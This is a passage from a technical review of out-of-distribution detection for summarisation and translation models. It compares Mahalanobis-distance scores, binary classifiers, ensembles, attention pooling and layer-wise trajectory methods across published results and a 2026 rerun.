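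The AUROC compares each OOD dataset only with the in-domain data, so it doesn't show whether a score separates near shifts from far ones. Ren and colleagues therefore plotted the distributions of the scores. The RMDs of the two news collections lie between those of BBC articles and those of the dialogues and stories, whereas the binary logits of near and far datasets largely overlap. The binary classifier is trained only to separate BBC articles from web pages, not to score chats as further out-of-domain than CNN articles. RMD may therefore be the better choice for accepting news from any publisher while rejecting chats, despite its lower AUROC.

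### Translation

Detection is harder in translation. The table shows the AUROCs of the main scores.

| Test set | Perplexity | MD, input | MD, output | RMD, input | RMD, output | Binary logits, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newstest2014 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.609 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.864 |
| News discussions (development set) | 0.496 | 0.671 | 0.733 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.904 |
| News discussions (test set) | 0.494 | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.904 |
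| Law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 0.485 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.813 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.838 | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.963 |
| IT | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.928 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| MTNT | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.963 |

Perplexity has an AUROC below 0.5 on six of the nine test sets. On IT, its AUROC is 0.343, which means the model is more confident about the unfamiliar sentence than about the held-out one in about two out of three pairs.

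Subtracting the background distance helps a great deal in translation. With input embeddings, RMD improves on MD by 0.264 on newstest2014 and by 0.275 on MTNT. This may be because the texts are short. The average of a sentence's few token vectors fluctuates more than the average of an article's hundreds. The distances to the in-domain and background Gaussians share much of this fluctuation, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part.

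Law is the exception, with an AUROC of 0.389 for the input RMD, so legal sentences usually score as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training source itself. Legal sentences also share many words with the training data, so the problem may lie more in labelling the law dataset as out-of-distribution than in the detector.

Ren and colleagues also tested two existing tools for judging translations without a human reference. COMET is a large multilingual model fine-tuned on human ratings of translations, and Prism is the perplexity of a translation under a separate model trained on 39 languages. COMET's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar texts is between 0.43 and 0.64 on eight of the nine test sets, and Prism does little better. For summarisation, they tested a model that estimates whether the article supports the summary, and its AUROC was only 0.440 on CNN/DailyMail. These tools are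 meant to rate outputs, and a correct translation of an unfamiliar sentence should get a good rating, so the low values don't show that the tools rate outputs poorly.

As reported earlier, replacing the ParaCrawl background with sentences from C4 barely changed the input RMD except on law. The binary-logit score showed a similar pattern in the same test. With input embeddings, its AUROC changed by at most 0.037 on the other eight test sets but fell from 0.485 to 0.285 on law. With output embeddings, it rose by between 0.011 and 0.071 on the other eight and fell from 0.507 to 0.294 on law.

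Measured by the AUROC of the input RMD, both backgrounds put the datasets in nearly the same order of unfamiliarity, though Ren and colleagues state that the order is the same. When C4 replaces ParaCrawl, IT drops from second place to fourth and newstest2014 moves ahead of the medical texts. These changes are small, but the result on law shows that the score of a text close to the training data can be sensitive to the choice of background.

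### A rerun in 2026

Hofmann and colleagues developed a detector that replaces the plain average of token vectors with a learned, weighted one. To compare it with existing methods, they reran the older scores on the same two tasks, but left out ForumSum because it had been retracted. The ForumSum column in the summarisation results should therefore carry little weight, though Reddit TIFU and SAMSum support the same conclusion about far shifts.

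The near-shift results on CNN/DailyMail are the most informative for summarisation. The table shows the AUROCs from both studies and the FPR95 from the rerun.

| Score | AUROC, Ren and colleagues | AUROC, Hofmann and colleagues | FPR95, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.417 | 77.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, input | 0.887 | 0.543 | 99.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, output | 0.860 | 0.742 | 73.4% |
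| MD, input | 0.651 | 0.690 | 92.2% |
| MD, output | 0.944 | 0.627 | 89.5% |
| RMD, input | 0.828 | 0.814 | 62.6% |
| RMD, output | 0.958 | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| Binary logits, input | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.8% |
| Binary logits, output | 0.989 | 0.985 | 5.8% |

For RMD and binary logits, the two scores that Ren and colleagues recommend, all four AUROCs are within 0.03 of the original values. Perplexity performs as poorly as before. But the AUROC drops from 0.944 to 0.627 for the output MD and from 0.887 to 0.543 for the input nearest-neighbour score. Chance variation in the test samples can't explain such large drops, because the standard deviations across five data splits are below 0.004 for both scores.

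The FPR95 column also shows that a score with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar texts. The input RMD has an AUROC of 0.814, yet a filter based on it that rejects 5% of BBC articles would let through almost two thirds of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Perplexity has a much lower AUROC than the input MD but a better FPR95. A filter based on perplexity would reject 22% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles while rejecting 5% of BBC articles. So although the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles mostly have low perplexity, a sizeable minority have unusually high perplexity.

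The two studies differ in several ways that could have affected the output MD. Hofmann and colleagues extracted embeddings from 100,000 XSum texts, whereas Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to 10,000. Ren's group used human-written reference summaries for this fit, while Hofmann's algorithm computes output embeddings from the decoder's own output, which suggests that its Gaussian was fitted to machine-written summaries. Neither paper isolates the effect of these choices.

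One clue is that the output RMD barely changed, even though the output MD is one of its two terms. Whatever lowered the MD's AUROC probably affected the distance to the background in a similar way and so mostly cancelled out. If so, another advantage of RMD is that its results may depend less on set-up details that papers rarely discuss.

Differences in $k$ or in the number of training texts searched may have contributed to the drop in the input nearest-neighbour score. Decoding settings can't explain that drop, because the score uses only the encoder's embeddings. They can affect the output scores, because they change which summary the model writes.

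### Perplexity in the translation rerun

The two studies disagree more about translation, where they differ on the score that looked worst in 2022. The table gives AUROCs for the eight test sets that both studies used.

| Test set | Perplexity, 2022 | Perplexity, 2026 | Input MD, 2022 | Input MD, 2026 | Input RMD, 2022 | Input RMD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newstest2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.798 | 0.848 |
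| News discussions (development set) | 0.496 | 0.728 | 0.671 | 0.620 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| News discussions (test set) | 0.494 | 0.734 | 0.670 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.876 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.451 | 0.511 | 0.605 | 0.389 | 0.301 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.731 | 0.704 | 0.786 | 0.840 | 0.672 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.957 | 0.962 |
| IT | 0.343 | 0.913 | 0.828 | 0.933 | 0.959 | 0.882 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.969 | 0.910 |
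| Mean | 0.459 | 0.723 | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.830 | 0.792 |

In the rerun, perplexity detects IT texts and subtitles well, with an AUROC of 0.913 on both, up from 0.343 and 0.359. On average it is slightly better than the input MD but still worse than the input RMD. Of the scores that both studies tested, the binary-logit score has the highest average, at 0.847 with input embeddings, almost the same as the 0.851 average of its 2022 values over these eight test sets.

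In the 2022 results, the plain input MD beat the input RMD only on law. In the rerun, it also beat it on IT and medical texts, so subtracting the background distance made detection worse on three of the eight test sets. RMD still has the higher average because it is much better on the news, discussion and Koran texts. Its FPR95 is also less impressive than its AUROC. On newstest2014, it has an AUROC of 0.848 but an FPR95 of 83%.

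Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity works well in translation because a source sentence allows few correct translations. A model translating text from a familiar domain can therefore usually be confident, and low confidence is a sign that something is wrong. They contrast this with summarisation, where an article allows many good summaries, so a model spreads its probability over several of them even when the article is familiar. This plausibly explains why perplexity works better in translation than in summarisation, but not why the two studies disagree, since they ran the same task on the same test collections.

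A reversed sign in one of the calculations wouldn't explain it either. Correcting the sign would change the 2022 value for IT to 0.657, still far below 0.913. It would also put the two studies' results on opposite sides of chance (0.5) for both the Koran and newstest2014, where the reported values are all above 0.5.

Hofmann and colleagues trained their translation model for 100,000 steps, a twentieth of the 2 million in the original study, and used AdamW instead of Adafactor as the optimiser. The shorter training could matter a great deal, because perplexity depends directly on how confident a model has become. They don't report a BLEU score, so it is unclear whether their model translates as well as the original.

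Decoding may also have differed. Ren and colleagues used beam search, keeping the ten most probable partial translations at each step and adjusting for length when choosing among the finished ones. The 2026 paper does not give its decoding settings. A different search procedure produces different translations and therefore different perplexities. But decoding can't explain all the differences, because the input scores also changed, and the encoder produces the input embeddings before any decoding takes place. The input MD on IT rose from 0.828 to 0.933, and the input RMD on medical texts fell from 0.840 to 0.672. The models, the data samples or both must also have contributed.

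The standard deviations in the rerun don't show how much the AUROC of perplexity varies between translators trained in the same way. They cover five data splits and training runs, but the one for perplexity on IT is 0.00 percentage points. Retraining a translator would almost certainly change its perplexities a little, so the five runs probably shared one translator. Someone could measure the variation by training several translators for 2 million steps and computing the AUROC at regular intervals.

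For now, the 2022 claim that perplexity is unsuited to OOD detection is better supported for summarisation than for translation. Even in summarisation, the problem is partly specific to perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues also tested entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, whereas perplexity uses only the probability of the token the model chose. Entropy's average AUROC over the four summarisation datasets was 0.793, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. On CNN/DailyMail, though, entropy reached only 0.598.

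They also compared perplexity with MD on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of texts. The model generated no text, so perplexity measured how improbable the input was under it. Perplexity had the higher AUROC on four of the five OOD datasets and averaged 0.776, against 0.678 for MD. The gap was largest on posts from the forum 4chan, with 0.651 for perplexity and 0.353 for MD. MD was better only on companies' annual reports, where both scores were close to chance. This result does not contradict the summarisation results, because perplexity of the input differs from perplexity of a generated summary. It does show that the ranking of the two scores can reverse when the model and the type of data change.

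### Input or output embeddings

Ren and colleagues observe that output scores work better for summarisation and input scores for translation, but their tables support this only for some of the scores. In summarisation, MD and RMD do clearly better with output embeddings on the two near-shift datasets, but the binary-logit score does slightly better with input embeddings on CNN/DailyMail. In translation, RMD and the binary-logit score usually do better with input embeddings, while MD does better with output embeddings on eight of the nine test sets.

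For summarisation, they suggest that poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from reference summaries and so have unusual output embeddings. This conjecture fits the copyright sentence well. A CNN article can closely resemble a BBC article, so its input embedding may look familiar, but a copyright notice is very different from a one-sentence news summary. The summariser may also write similar notices for some of the web pages in C4. The background Gaussian would then describe them too, which would raise the RMD of such an output further.

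They offer no explanation for translation. A plausible one is that a translation has almost the same content as its source, so the output embedding adds little information about whether the sentence is familiar. Decoding errors could then make the output embedding a noisier version of the input embedding. But such noise should also hurt the MD, which improved with output embeddings in the 2022 study.

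In their rerun, Hofmann and colleagues again found that RMD does better with output embeddings than with input embeddings in near-shift summarisation, scoring 0.934 against 0.814 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.974 against 0.917 on Newsroom. For MD on CNN/DailyMail, input embeddings did better, with 0.690 against 0.627. In translation, the averages for input and output embeddings differ by 0.001 or less for both RMD and the binary-logit score. The preference for input embeddings in translation may therefore be specific to the model that Ren's group trained, and there is little reason to build a general theory on it.

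### Comparison with deep ensembles

The dropout ensemble in the summarisation experiments is a substitute for a deep ensemble, which consists of several separately trained models and takes more compute. If the models disagree about an input, it is probably unfamiliar to all of them. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, compared ensemble methods with MD on translation, summarisation and question answering, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. They used different models from Ren's group: mBART for translation, BART for summarisation and T5 for question answering.

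The ensemble scores measure either total uncertainty or only the disagreement between models. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction. It is high if every model spreads its probability over many tokens, or if each model gives a high probability to a different token. Mutual information measures only the disagreement. It is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Suppose two models each give a probability of 1 to a different token. The combined prediction then gives each token a probability of 1/2, and the mutual information is at its maximum. If both models instead give each token a probability of 1/2, the combined prediction is the same, but the mutual information is zero.

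The distance scores were the plain MD and a variant called robust density estimation (RDE), neither of which uses background data. RDE reduces the embeddings to the directions in which they vary most. It then estimates the covariance matrix from a tightly clustered part of the training data, so that a few odd texts can't distort it.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested three kinds of unfamiliar input: texts from another dataset, texts in another language, and in-domain texts with their tokens in random order. MD performed best in most settings, often by a wide margin. For a model trained to translate English into German, most ensemble scores did worse than chance on French input, because the models were more confident about French than about English. The ensembles also failed when T5 received questions in Russian, while MD with input embeddings worked well. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest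 that such input leads the model to generate frequent tokens, which it can predict with confidence even though they are unrelated to the question.

In translation, MD separated sentences with shuffled tokens from normal ones very clearly and did better than every ensemble score. This shows that the average of the hidden states retains some information about word order. Each hidden state depends on the tokens around it, so shuffling a sentence changes the hidden states and therefore their average, whereas it would not change an average of fixed word vectors.

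For a model that translates English into Russian, however, the distance scores did slightly worse than the other methods on French text and Reddit comments. RDE with input embeddings also performed poorly when XSum was the in-domain dataset, although MD did well there. By reducing the number of directions, RDE may have removed the ones that distinguish BBC news from other texts, but the paper does not establish this.

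The plain MD succeeded here on larger shifts than the one to CNN/DailyMail, where its AUROC was 0.651. In summarisation, Vazhentsev and colleagues used four datasets (XSum, emails, film reviews and debates), each in turn as in-domain and OOD data. These differ from one another much more than BBC articles do from CNN articles. Ren and colleagues also found an AUROC of at least 0.97 on far shifts for MD without background data. The experiments with ensembles therefore confirm that a simple distance can detect large shifts with little computation, but they did not include news from another publisher, on which the input MD performed poorly in both 2022 and 2026.

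## What averaging and the choice of layer discard

The input MD may miss CNN articles because of the embedding rather than the way it measures distance. Ren and colleagues reduce a text to one vector by keeping only the final layer's hidden states and averaging them over all tokens. For a 500-token article in the large PEGASUS model, averaging reduces 512,000 numbers to 1,024. If either step removes a difference between BBC and CNN articles, the MD, the RMD and the binary-logit score all miss it.

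### Texts with the same average

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with averaging in an artificial example where every text has two tokens and every token vector has two coordinates. In an in-domain text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an OOD text, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No OOD token is close to an in-domain one, but both kinds of text have an average close to (0, 0). So neither the MD nor any other score computed from the average can separate them, however much background data it uses.

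Real hidden states are less extreme than this example. Each one reflects the tokens around it, which is why shuffling a sentence changed its average in the experiments of Vazhentsev and colleagues. An odd combination of tokens therefore usually changes the average somewhat. The example proves that averaging can hide an OOD text completely, but experiments are needed to measure how much it hides in practice.

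### Attention pooling

The detector that Hofmann and colleagues propose, AP-OOD, keeps the general form of the MD but replaces the plain average. Its starting point is that the MD can be written as a sum of squared projections:

$$\mathrm{MD}(\bar z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(w_j^T \bar z - w_j^T \mu\right)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average embedding of the text, and the vectors $w_1, \dots, w_d$ satisfy $\sum_j w_j w_j^T = \Sigma^{-1}$. One choice is to take the unit eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, along which the training embeddings are uncorrelated, and divide each by the standard deviation in its direction. Each term of the sum is then the square of the number of standard deviations between $\bar z$ and the mean in one direction.

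AP-OOD computes a different weighted average of the tokens for each direction. If the text has the token vectors $z_1, \dots, z_S$, the average for direction $j$ is

$$\bar z_j = \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_{js} z_s, \qquad a_{js} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^T z_s)}{\sum_{s'=1}^{S} \exp(\beta\, w_j^T z_{s'})}$$

The weights add up to 1, and a token gets more weight if its vector points further in the direction $w_j$. This is called attention pooling because transformers combine tokens in a similar way in their attention layers, and $w_j$ is called a query. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how unequal the weights are. If two tokens have projections of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.5 and 0.5 when $\beta$ is 0, about 0.73 and 0.27 when it is 0.5, and about 0.98 and 0.02 when it is 2. As $\beta$ grows, the result depends increasingly on the single token with the largest projection.

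The reference point changes in the same way. AP-OOD joins all the training texts end to end and pools their tokens with the same query, which gives a separate $\mu_j$ for each direction. The score is

$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(w_j^T \bar z_j - w_j^T \mu_j\right)^2$$

where $Z$ stands for all the token vectors of the text and $M$ is the number of directions, which need not equal $d$.

In the artificial example with the query $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens of an in-domain text have projections of 2 and −2, and their weights of 0.98 and 0.02 give a pooled projection of about 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a projection of 0, so the pooled projection is also 0. The reference value is about 1.93, so the distance is about 0 for the in-domain text and about 3.7 for the OOD text. This separation requires a suitable query. With $w = (1, 0)$, both texts have projections of 1 and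 −1 and get the same score.

AP-OOD therefore learns its queries from in-domain texts, while the language model itself stays unchanged. For $N$ training texts, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(Z_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \lVert w_j\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards small distances for the training texts. By itself it would shrink every $w_j$ to zero, which would give every text, familiar or not, a distance of zero. The second term prevents this by penalising short vectors. If $\beta = 0$ and the training embeddings have variance $\sigma^2$ along the direction of $w_j$, the best length for $w_j$ is $1/\sigma$, the same scaling as in the MD.

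Hofmann and colleagues trained a single query on the artificial in-domain texts. It moved close to one of the two places where in-domain tokens lie, and the score then separated the two kinds of text perfectly. They computed the weights from the Euclidean distance between query and token, which tends to work better in two dimensions. On real articles, this variant did much worse than the projections in the formula above, with a mean FPR95 of 46.68% against 3.96% for summarisation inputs.

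In the main experiments, each squared term, called a head, uses several queries, and the weights run over all pairs of tokens and queries. The number of heads times the number of queries per head equals $d$, so AP-OOD has as many parameters as the covariance matrix has entries. For PEGASUS, several hundred heads with few queries each worked much better than a few heads with many queries each. The mean FPR95 on summarisation inputs was 3.61% with 512 heads of two queries, but 30.39% with one head of 1,024 queries.

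### Why an inverse temperature of zero gives back the MD

If $\beta$ is 0, every token gets the weight $1/S$, and attention pooling becomes ordinary averaging. With one query per head, $d$ heads and training texts of equal length, the score then has the same form as the MD. The texts must be equally long because $\mu_j$ averages over tokens, which gives longer texts more weight.

However, training AP-OOD with $\beta = 0$ doesn't produce the MD. On summarisation inputs it gave a mean FPR95 of 58.64%, compared with 39.69% for the MD computed directly from the covariance matrix. Hofmann and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the form of the loss may explain it. With one query per head, a direction scaled to its best length contributes $1 + \log \sigma^2$ to the loss, which is smallest where the training texts vary least. All heads therefore have the same optimum, and no term in the loss makes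 them learn different directions, whereas the MD uses $d$ different directions. The test also used 256 heads instead of 1,024.

When $\beta$ is positive, the loss can have many local minima, so heads that are initialized differently can learn different queries. Hofmann and colleagues found that adding a second head did not change how the first one trained. They compare adding heads to adding models to an ensemble.

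### Results of attention pooling

The table gives the FPR95 for summarisation with input embeddings. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map in-domain embeddings into as small a sphere as possible and uses the distance from the sphere's centre as the score. Deep SAD extends Deep SVDD by also learning from background texts.

| Score | Web texts used for fitting | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Mean |
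|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | no | 92.16% | 64.02% | 2.43% | 0.17% | 39.69% |
| Deep SVDD | no | 74.20% | 36.05% | 0.39% | 0.72% | 27.84% |
| AP-OOD | no | 12.88% | 5.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.67% |
| RMD | yes | 62.60% | 28.41% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 22.75% |
| Binary logits | yes | 1.81% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.97% |
| Deep SAD | yes | 1.18% | 1.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.67% |
| AP-OOD | yes | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.11% |

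When fitted without web texts, AP-OOD fails to flag 13% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 92% for the MD. It also does much better than the RMD, which subtracts the distance to web pages but still starts from the plain average. The articles evidently differ from BBC news in ways that are present in their final-layer token vectors but mostly lost in the average.

The gain is smaller with output embeddings, where the mean FPR95 falls from 32.33% for Deep SVDD to 16.26% for AP-OOD. On Newsroom, Deep SVDD does better, with 20.67% against 28.18% for AP-OOD. On both news datasets, AP-OOD does better with input embeddings than with output embeddings, whereas the RMD does better with output embeddings. This may be because averaging loses more information from a long article than from a one-sentence summary, though the paper doesn't test the effect of length.

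Hofmann and colleagues call their method unsupervised when it is fitted without web texts, but they still use web texts to choose its settings. They tried five values of $\beta$ and four numbers of queries per head, and kept the combination that best separated in-domain texts from held-out web texts. The MD has no such settings. Someone using their method without web texts would have to guess, and a bad guess can make detection worse. With output embeddings, a $\beta$ of 0.25 gave a mean FPR95 of 33.68% and 1/32 gave 53.87%, both worse than Deep SVDD. With input embeddings, every positive value they tried still beat Deep SVDD.

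They also describe AP-OOD as relatively insensitive to $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2. This is fair for the mean AUROC on inputs, which stays above 0.95. But over the same range, the FPR95 on CNN/DailyMail rises from 11% to 63%, a large enough change to matter when running a filter.

To train on background data directly, AP-OOD treats $\exp(-d^2)$ as the probability that a text is in-domain. A distance of 0 gives a probability of 100%, and a distance of 1 gives about 37%. Training raises this probability for in-domain texts and lowers it for web pages. With 10,000 web pages, the mean FPR95 falls to 0.11%, compared with 0.97% for the binary-logit score. Both rates are so low that the difference would hardly matter in use, since either filter would also reject 5% of BBC articles. As before, the near-perfect results on CNN articles may partly reflect news articles in the web crawl.

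To see whether AP-OOD relies on a few strange tokens, Hofmann and colleagues displayed the token weights for one generated summary from each of the four OOD datasets. Different heads weighted the tokens differently, but the researchers found it hard to attribute the score to a single token or a small group. The method therefore doesn't readily explain why it flags a text. Four summaries are weak evidence about what the heads detect in general.

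AP-OOD needs little extra computation. It takes 6.6 milliseconds for a batch of 32 texts, which is about 13 times as long as the MD but less than a quarter of the encoder's running time, and negligible next to the time needed to generate the summaries.

### Translation remains difficult

Attention pooling helps much less in translation. Among methods fitted without background data, AP-OOD with output embeddings does best, with a mean FPR95 of 70.37%, compared with 77.08% for perplexity. A filter that rejects 5% of familiar sentences would therefore still accept most unfamiliar ones on average. AP-OOD's FPR95 ranges from 26% on IT texts to 94% on newstest2014. Entropy, which requires no training, has a lower FPR95 than AP-OOD on newstest2014, both sets of news discussions and the Koran.

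Background data matter more here than the pooling method. The input RMD has a mean FPR95 of 59.10% and the binary-logit score has 55.29%, although both use plain averages. Training AP-OOD on background sentences lowers its FPR95 to 49.40% with input embeddings. This is the best of these results, but about half of the unfamiliar sentences still pass.

Sentences are much shorter than articles, so averaging may hide less. The datasets are also harder to tell apart. The legal texts share much of their vocabulary with the training data and differ from it so little that no pooling method can be expected to separate the two. Even AP-OOD with background data accepts 96% of the legal sentences.

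### The length of an embedding

Averaging also produces a shorter vector when a text's token vectors point in different directions, because they partly cancel. The MD depends on length as well as direction, so these differences in length can cause errors that have little to do with how familiar an input is.

Müller and Hein studied this effect in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian with about a thousand coordinates, they would all have nearly the same length. The squared length is a sum over all the coordinates, and random variations in so many terms largely even out. In one model, SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got a low MD whether or not they were OOD.

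To check that length was responsible, Müller and Hein changed the length of the OOD vectors. Detection improved when they lengthened the vectors and got worse when they shortened them. The same effect explains why the MD often fails on images that should be easy to flag, such as a plain black square. An image with so little variation tends to produce weak activations throughout the network, and therefore a short feature vector.

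A model's classification accuracy does not predict whether its features suit the MD. SwinV2-B is 87.1% accurate on ImageNet, but its FPR95 was 58.2% on NINCO, a set of images that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. A vision Transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%, and its feature lengths varied roughly as expected under a Gaussian.

The MD assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix, and normalising the features, by dividing each vector by its length, also makes the classes more similar in spread. Müller and Hein measured how much the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared ones. Normalisation reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B but left it at 0.05 for the vision Transformer, where it was already small. With normalised features, another model, ConvNeXtV2-L, reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO.

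These results may not hold for averaged text embeddings, because the length of an averaged vector depends partly on how many tokens were averaged. Averaging more tokens cancels out more of the variation between them, so longer texts tend to have shorter vectors. Dividing by vector length could therefore remove information that helps distinguish a brief chat from a news article.

### Combining scores from several layers

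A Transformer computes a vector for each token at every layer, so a detector can use layers other than the last. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compares the layers of text classifiers built on three encoder-only models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), across at least 180 pairs of in-domain and OOD datasets in four languages. For a film-review classifier, the layer with the highest AUROC changed with the OOD dataset and was rarely the last.

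An earlier layer isn't necessarily a better default, because finding the best layer for a particular kind of OOD text requires examples of that kind, which are usually missing in practice. The paper therefore combines all the layers. It computes an OOD score at each layer, which gives a list of scores for every text, and then measures how unusual a new text's list is compared with those of the training texts. One method is an isolation forest, which splits the lists at random values and counts the splits needed to separate the new list from the others. Fewer splits indicate a more unusual list.

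The table shows the average AUROC for three scores. The second is the highest cosine similarity between the new embedding and any training embedding, which is equivalent to a nearest-neighbour search with $k = 1$. The third, integrated rank-weighted depth, projects the embeddings onto random directions, finds the share of training texts on whichever side of the new text has fewer, and averages this share over the directions. The average is close to a half for a central text and close to zero for an outlier.

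| Score | Final layer only | Mean of all layers' scores | Best learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

For the MD, the final layer does far better than the plain mean over layers and almost as well as the best combination, an isolation forest. The mean may do poorly because the MD has no upper limit, so one layer with very large distances can dominate the average. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, and for that score the mean does slightly better than the final layer alone.

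The AUROC of 0.99 comes from computing the cosine similarity at every layer and then the rank-weighted depth of the resulting list. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts, this combination wrongly flags 2% of in-domain texts, compared with 22% for the final layer's cosine similarity. But it is the best of many combinations compared, and the same depth measure applied to the MDs of all layers has an AUROC of 0.81, worse than the final layer's MD alone.

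*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* proposes that each layer represents different information about a text, and that information useful for OOD detection is scattered across the layers. This seems plausible for a classifier, because learning to predict class labels does not train the final layer to preserve details that don't help to tell the classes apart. The final layer of a text generator may preserve more, because it has to support a choice among thousands of tokens. The case against using the final layer is therefore weaker for summarisers and translators than the classifier results suggest.

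### Following an embedding from layer to layer

Final-layer embeddings failed badly in one test on text generators. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two decoder-only models, Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL, on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The near shifts were five other sets of word problems, and the far shifts were problems from five fields of more advanced mathematics, such as geometry and precalculus.

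Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the answers look too much alike. The problems "1 + 3" and "the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3" come from very different fields, but the answer to both is 4. Even different numbers are made of the same few digits. In the answers to a set of easy arithmetic problems, they counted 16,136 tokens but only 14 distinct ones, whereas a sample of 10,000 tokens from translations contained 2,980 distinct ones. The output embeddings of different kinds of problem therefore lie close together, which they call pattern collapse.

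Input embeddings have a related weakness, because similar wording does not imply similar mathematics. Using a separate sentence-embedding model, Wang and colleagues found that "2+3+4=?" was closer to a product of powers of $x$ and $y$ (cosine similarity 0.83) than to "8-0+9=?" (0.65).

Their alternative is to follow the embedding through the network. They average the output's token vectors at every layer, fit a separate Gaussian to the in-domain averages at each layer, and compute the MD there. If $f_l$ is the MD at layer $l$ of $L$ layers, the trajectory volatility score is

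$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lvert f_l - f_{l-1} \rvert$$

where $f_0$ is the MD of the vectors that enter the first layer. Suppose one text has MDs of 10, 12, 11 and 12, and another has 10, 30, 15 and 12. The final MD is 12 for both, so a final-layer detector can't distinguish them. The average change, however, is 1.3 for the first text and 12.7 for the second.

The table compares AUROCs, averaged over the datasets of each kind.

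| Score | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Final-layer MD, input | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Final-layer MD, output | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Trajectory volatility | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

With Llama2-7B, the output MD is worse than chance on near shifts, while the volatility score still works well. To find out why, Wang and colleagues plotted how far the average embedding moves from one layer to the next. In-domain and OOD problems looked similar up to about layer 20 of 32. After that, the changes soon became smaller for in-domain problems but stayed large for OOD ones. They interpret this early stabilisation to mean that the model has largely solved a familiar problem by then and makes only small adjustments afterwards. The plots measure only how much the embeddings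 move, so they can't establish whether the model has finished reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why trajectories should differ more when the outputs crowd together. The argument assumes that the embeddings at successive layers are independent. This is unrealistic because every layer starts from the result of the previous one, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method.

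Those experiments are small, however. MultiArith has 600 problems, 360 of them used for training. Llama2-7B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so a covariance matrix estimated from 360 texts can't be inverted without a workaround. The volatility score works despite the same problem at every layer, but with more data the final-layer MD might score above 0.445. The volatility score also wasn't better on every dataset. When Wang and colleagues set a threshold for Llama2-7B, the input MD detected more OOD problems on one of the ten datasets, 79% against 74%.

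A variant that smooths the trajectory gave mixed results. It raised the AUROC for far shifts with GPT2-XL from 0.935 to 0.965, but for near shifts with Llama2-7B it lowered the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.570. Both smoothed values are the best of five degrees of smoothing, so a poor choice of degree doesn't explain the drop. Without OOD examples, users can't reliably predict whether smoothing will help.

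The volatility score detects unfamiliar problems much better than it predicts wrong answers. For Llama2-7B, its Kendall's tau (a rank correlation between −1 and 1) with answer correctness was only about 0.16 for both near and far shifts, though this was still about twice the value for the next-best score.

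## Whether an unfamiliar input means a poor output

Wang and colleagues' volatility score detected unfamiliar mathematics problems far better than it predicted wrong answers. A system that uses an OOD score to decide when to answer needs the score to predict output quality. The usual argument is that language models produce worse outputs, on average, for unfamiliar inputs and that these inputs get higher scores, so abstaining when the score is high raises the average quality of the remaining outputs.

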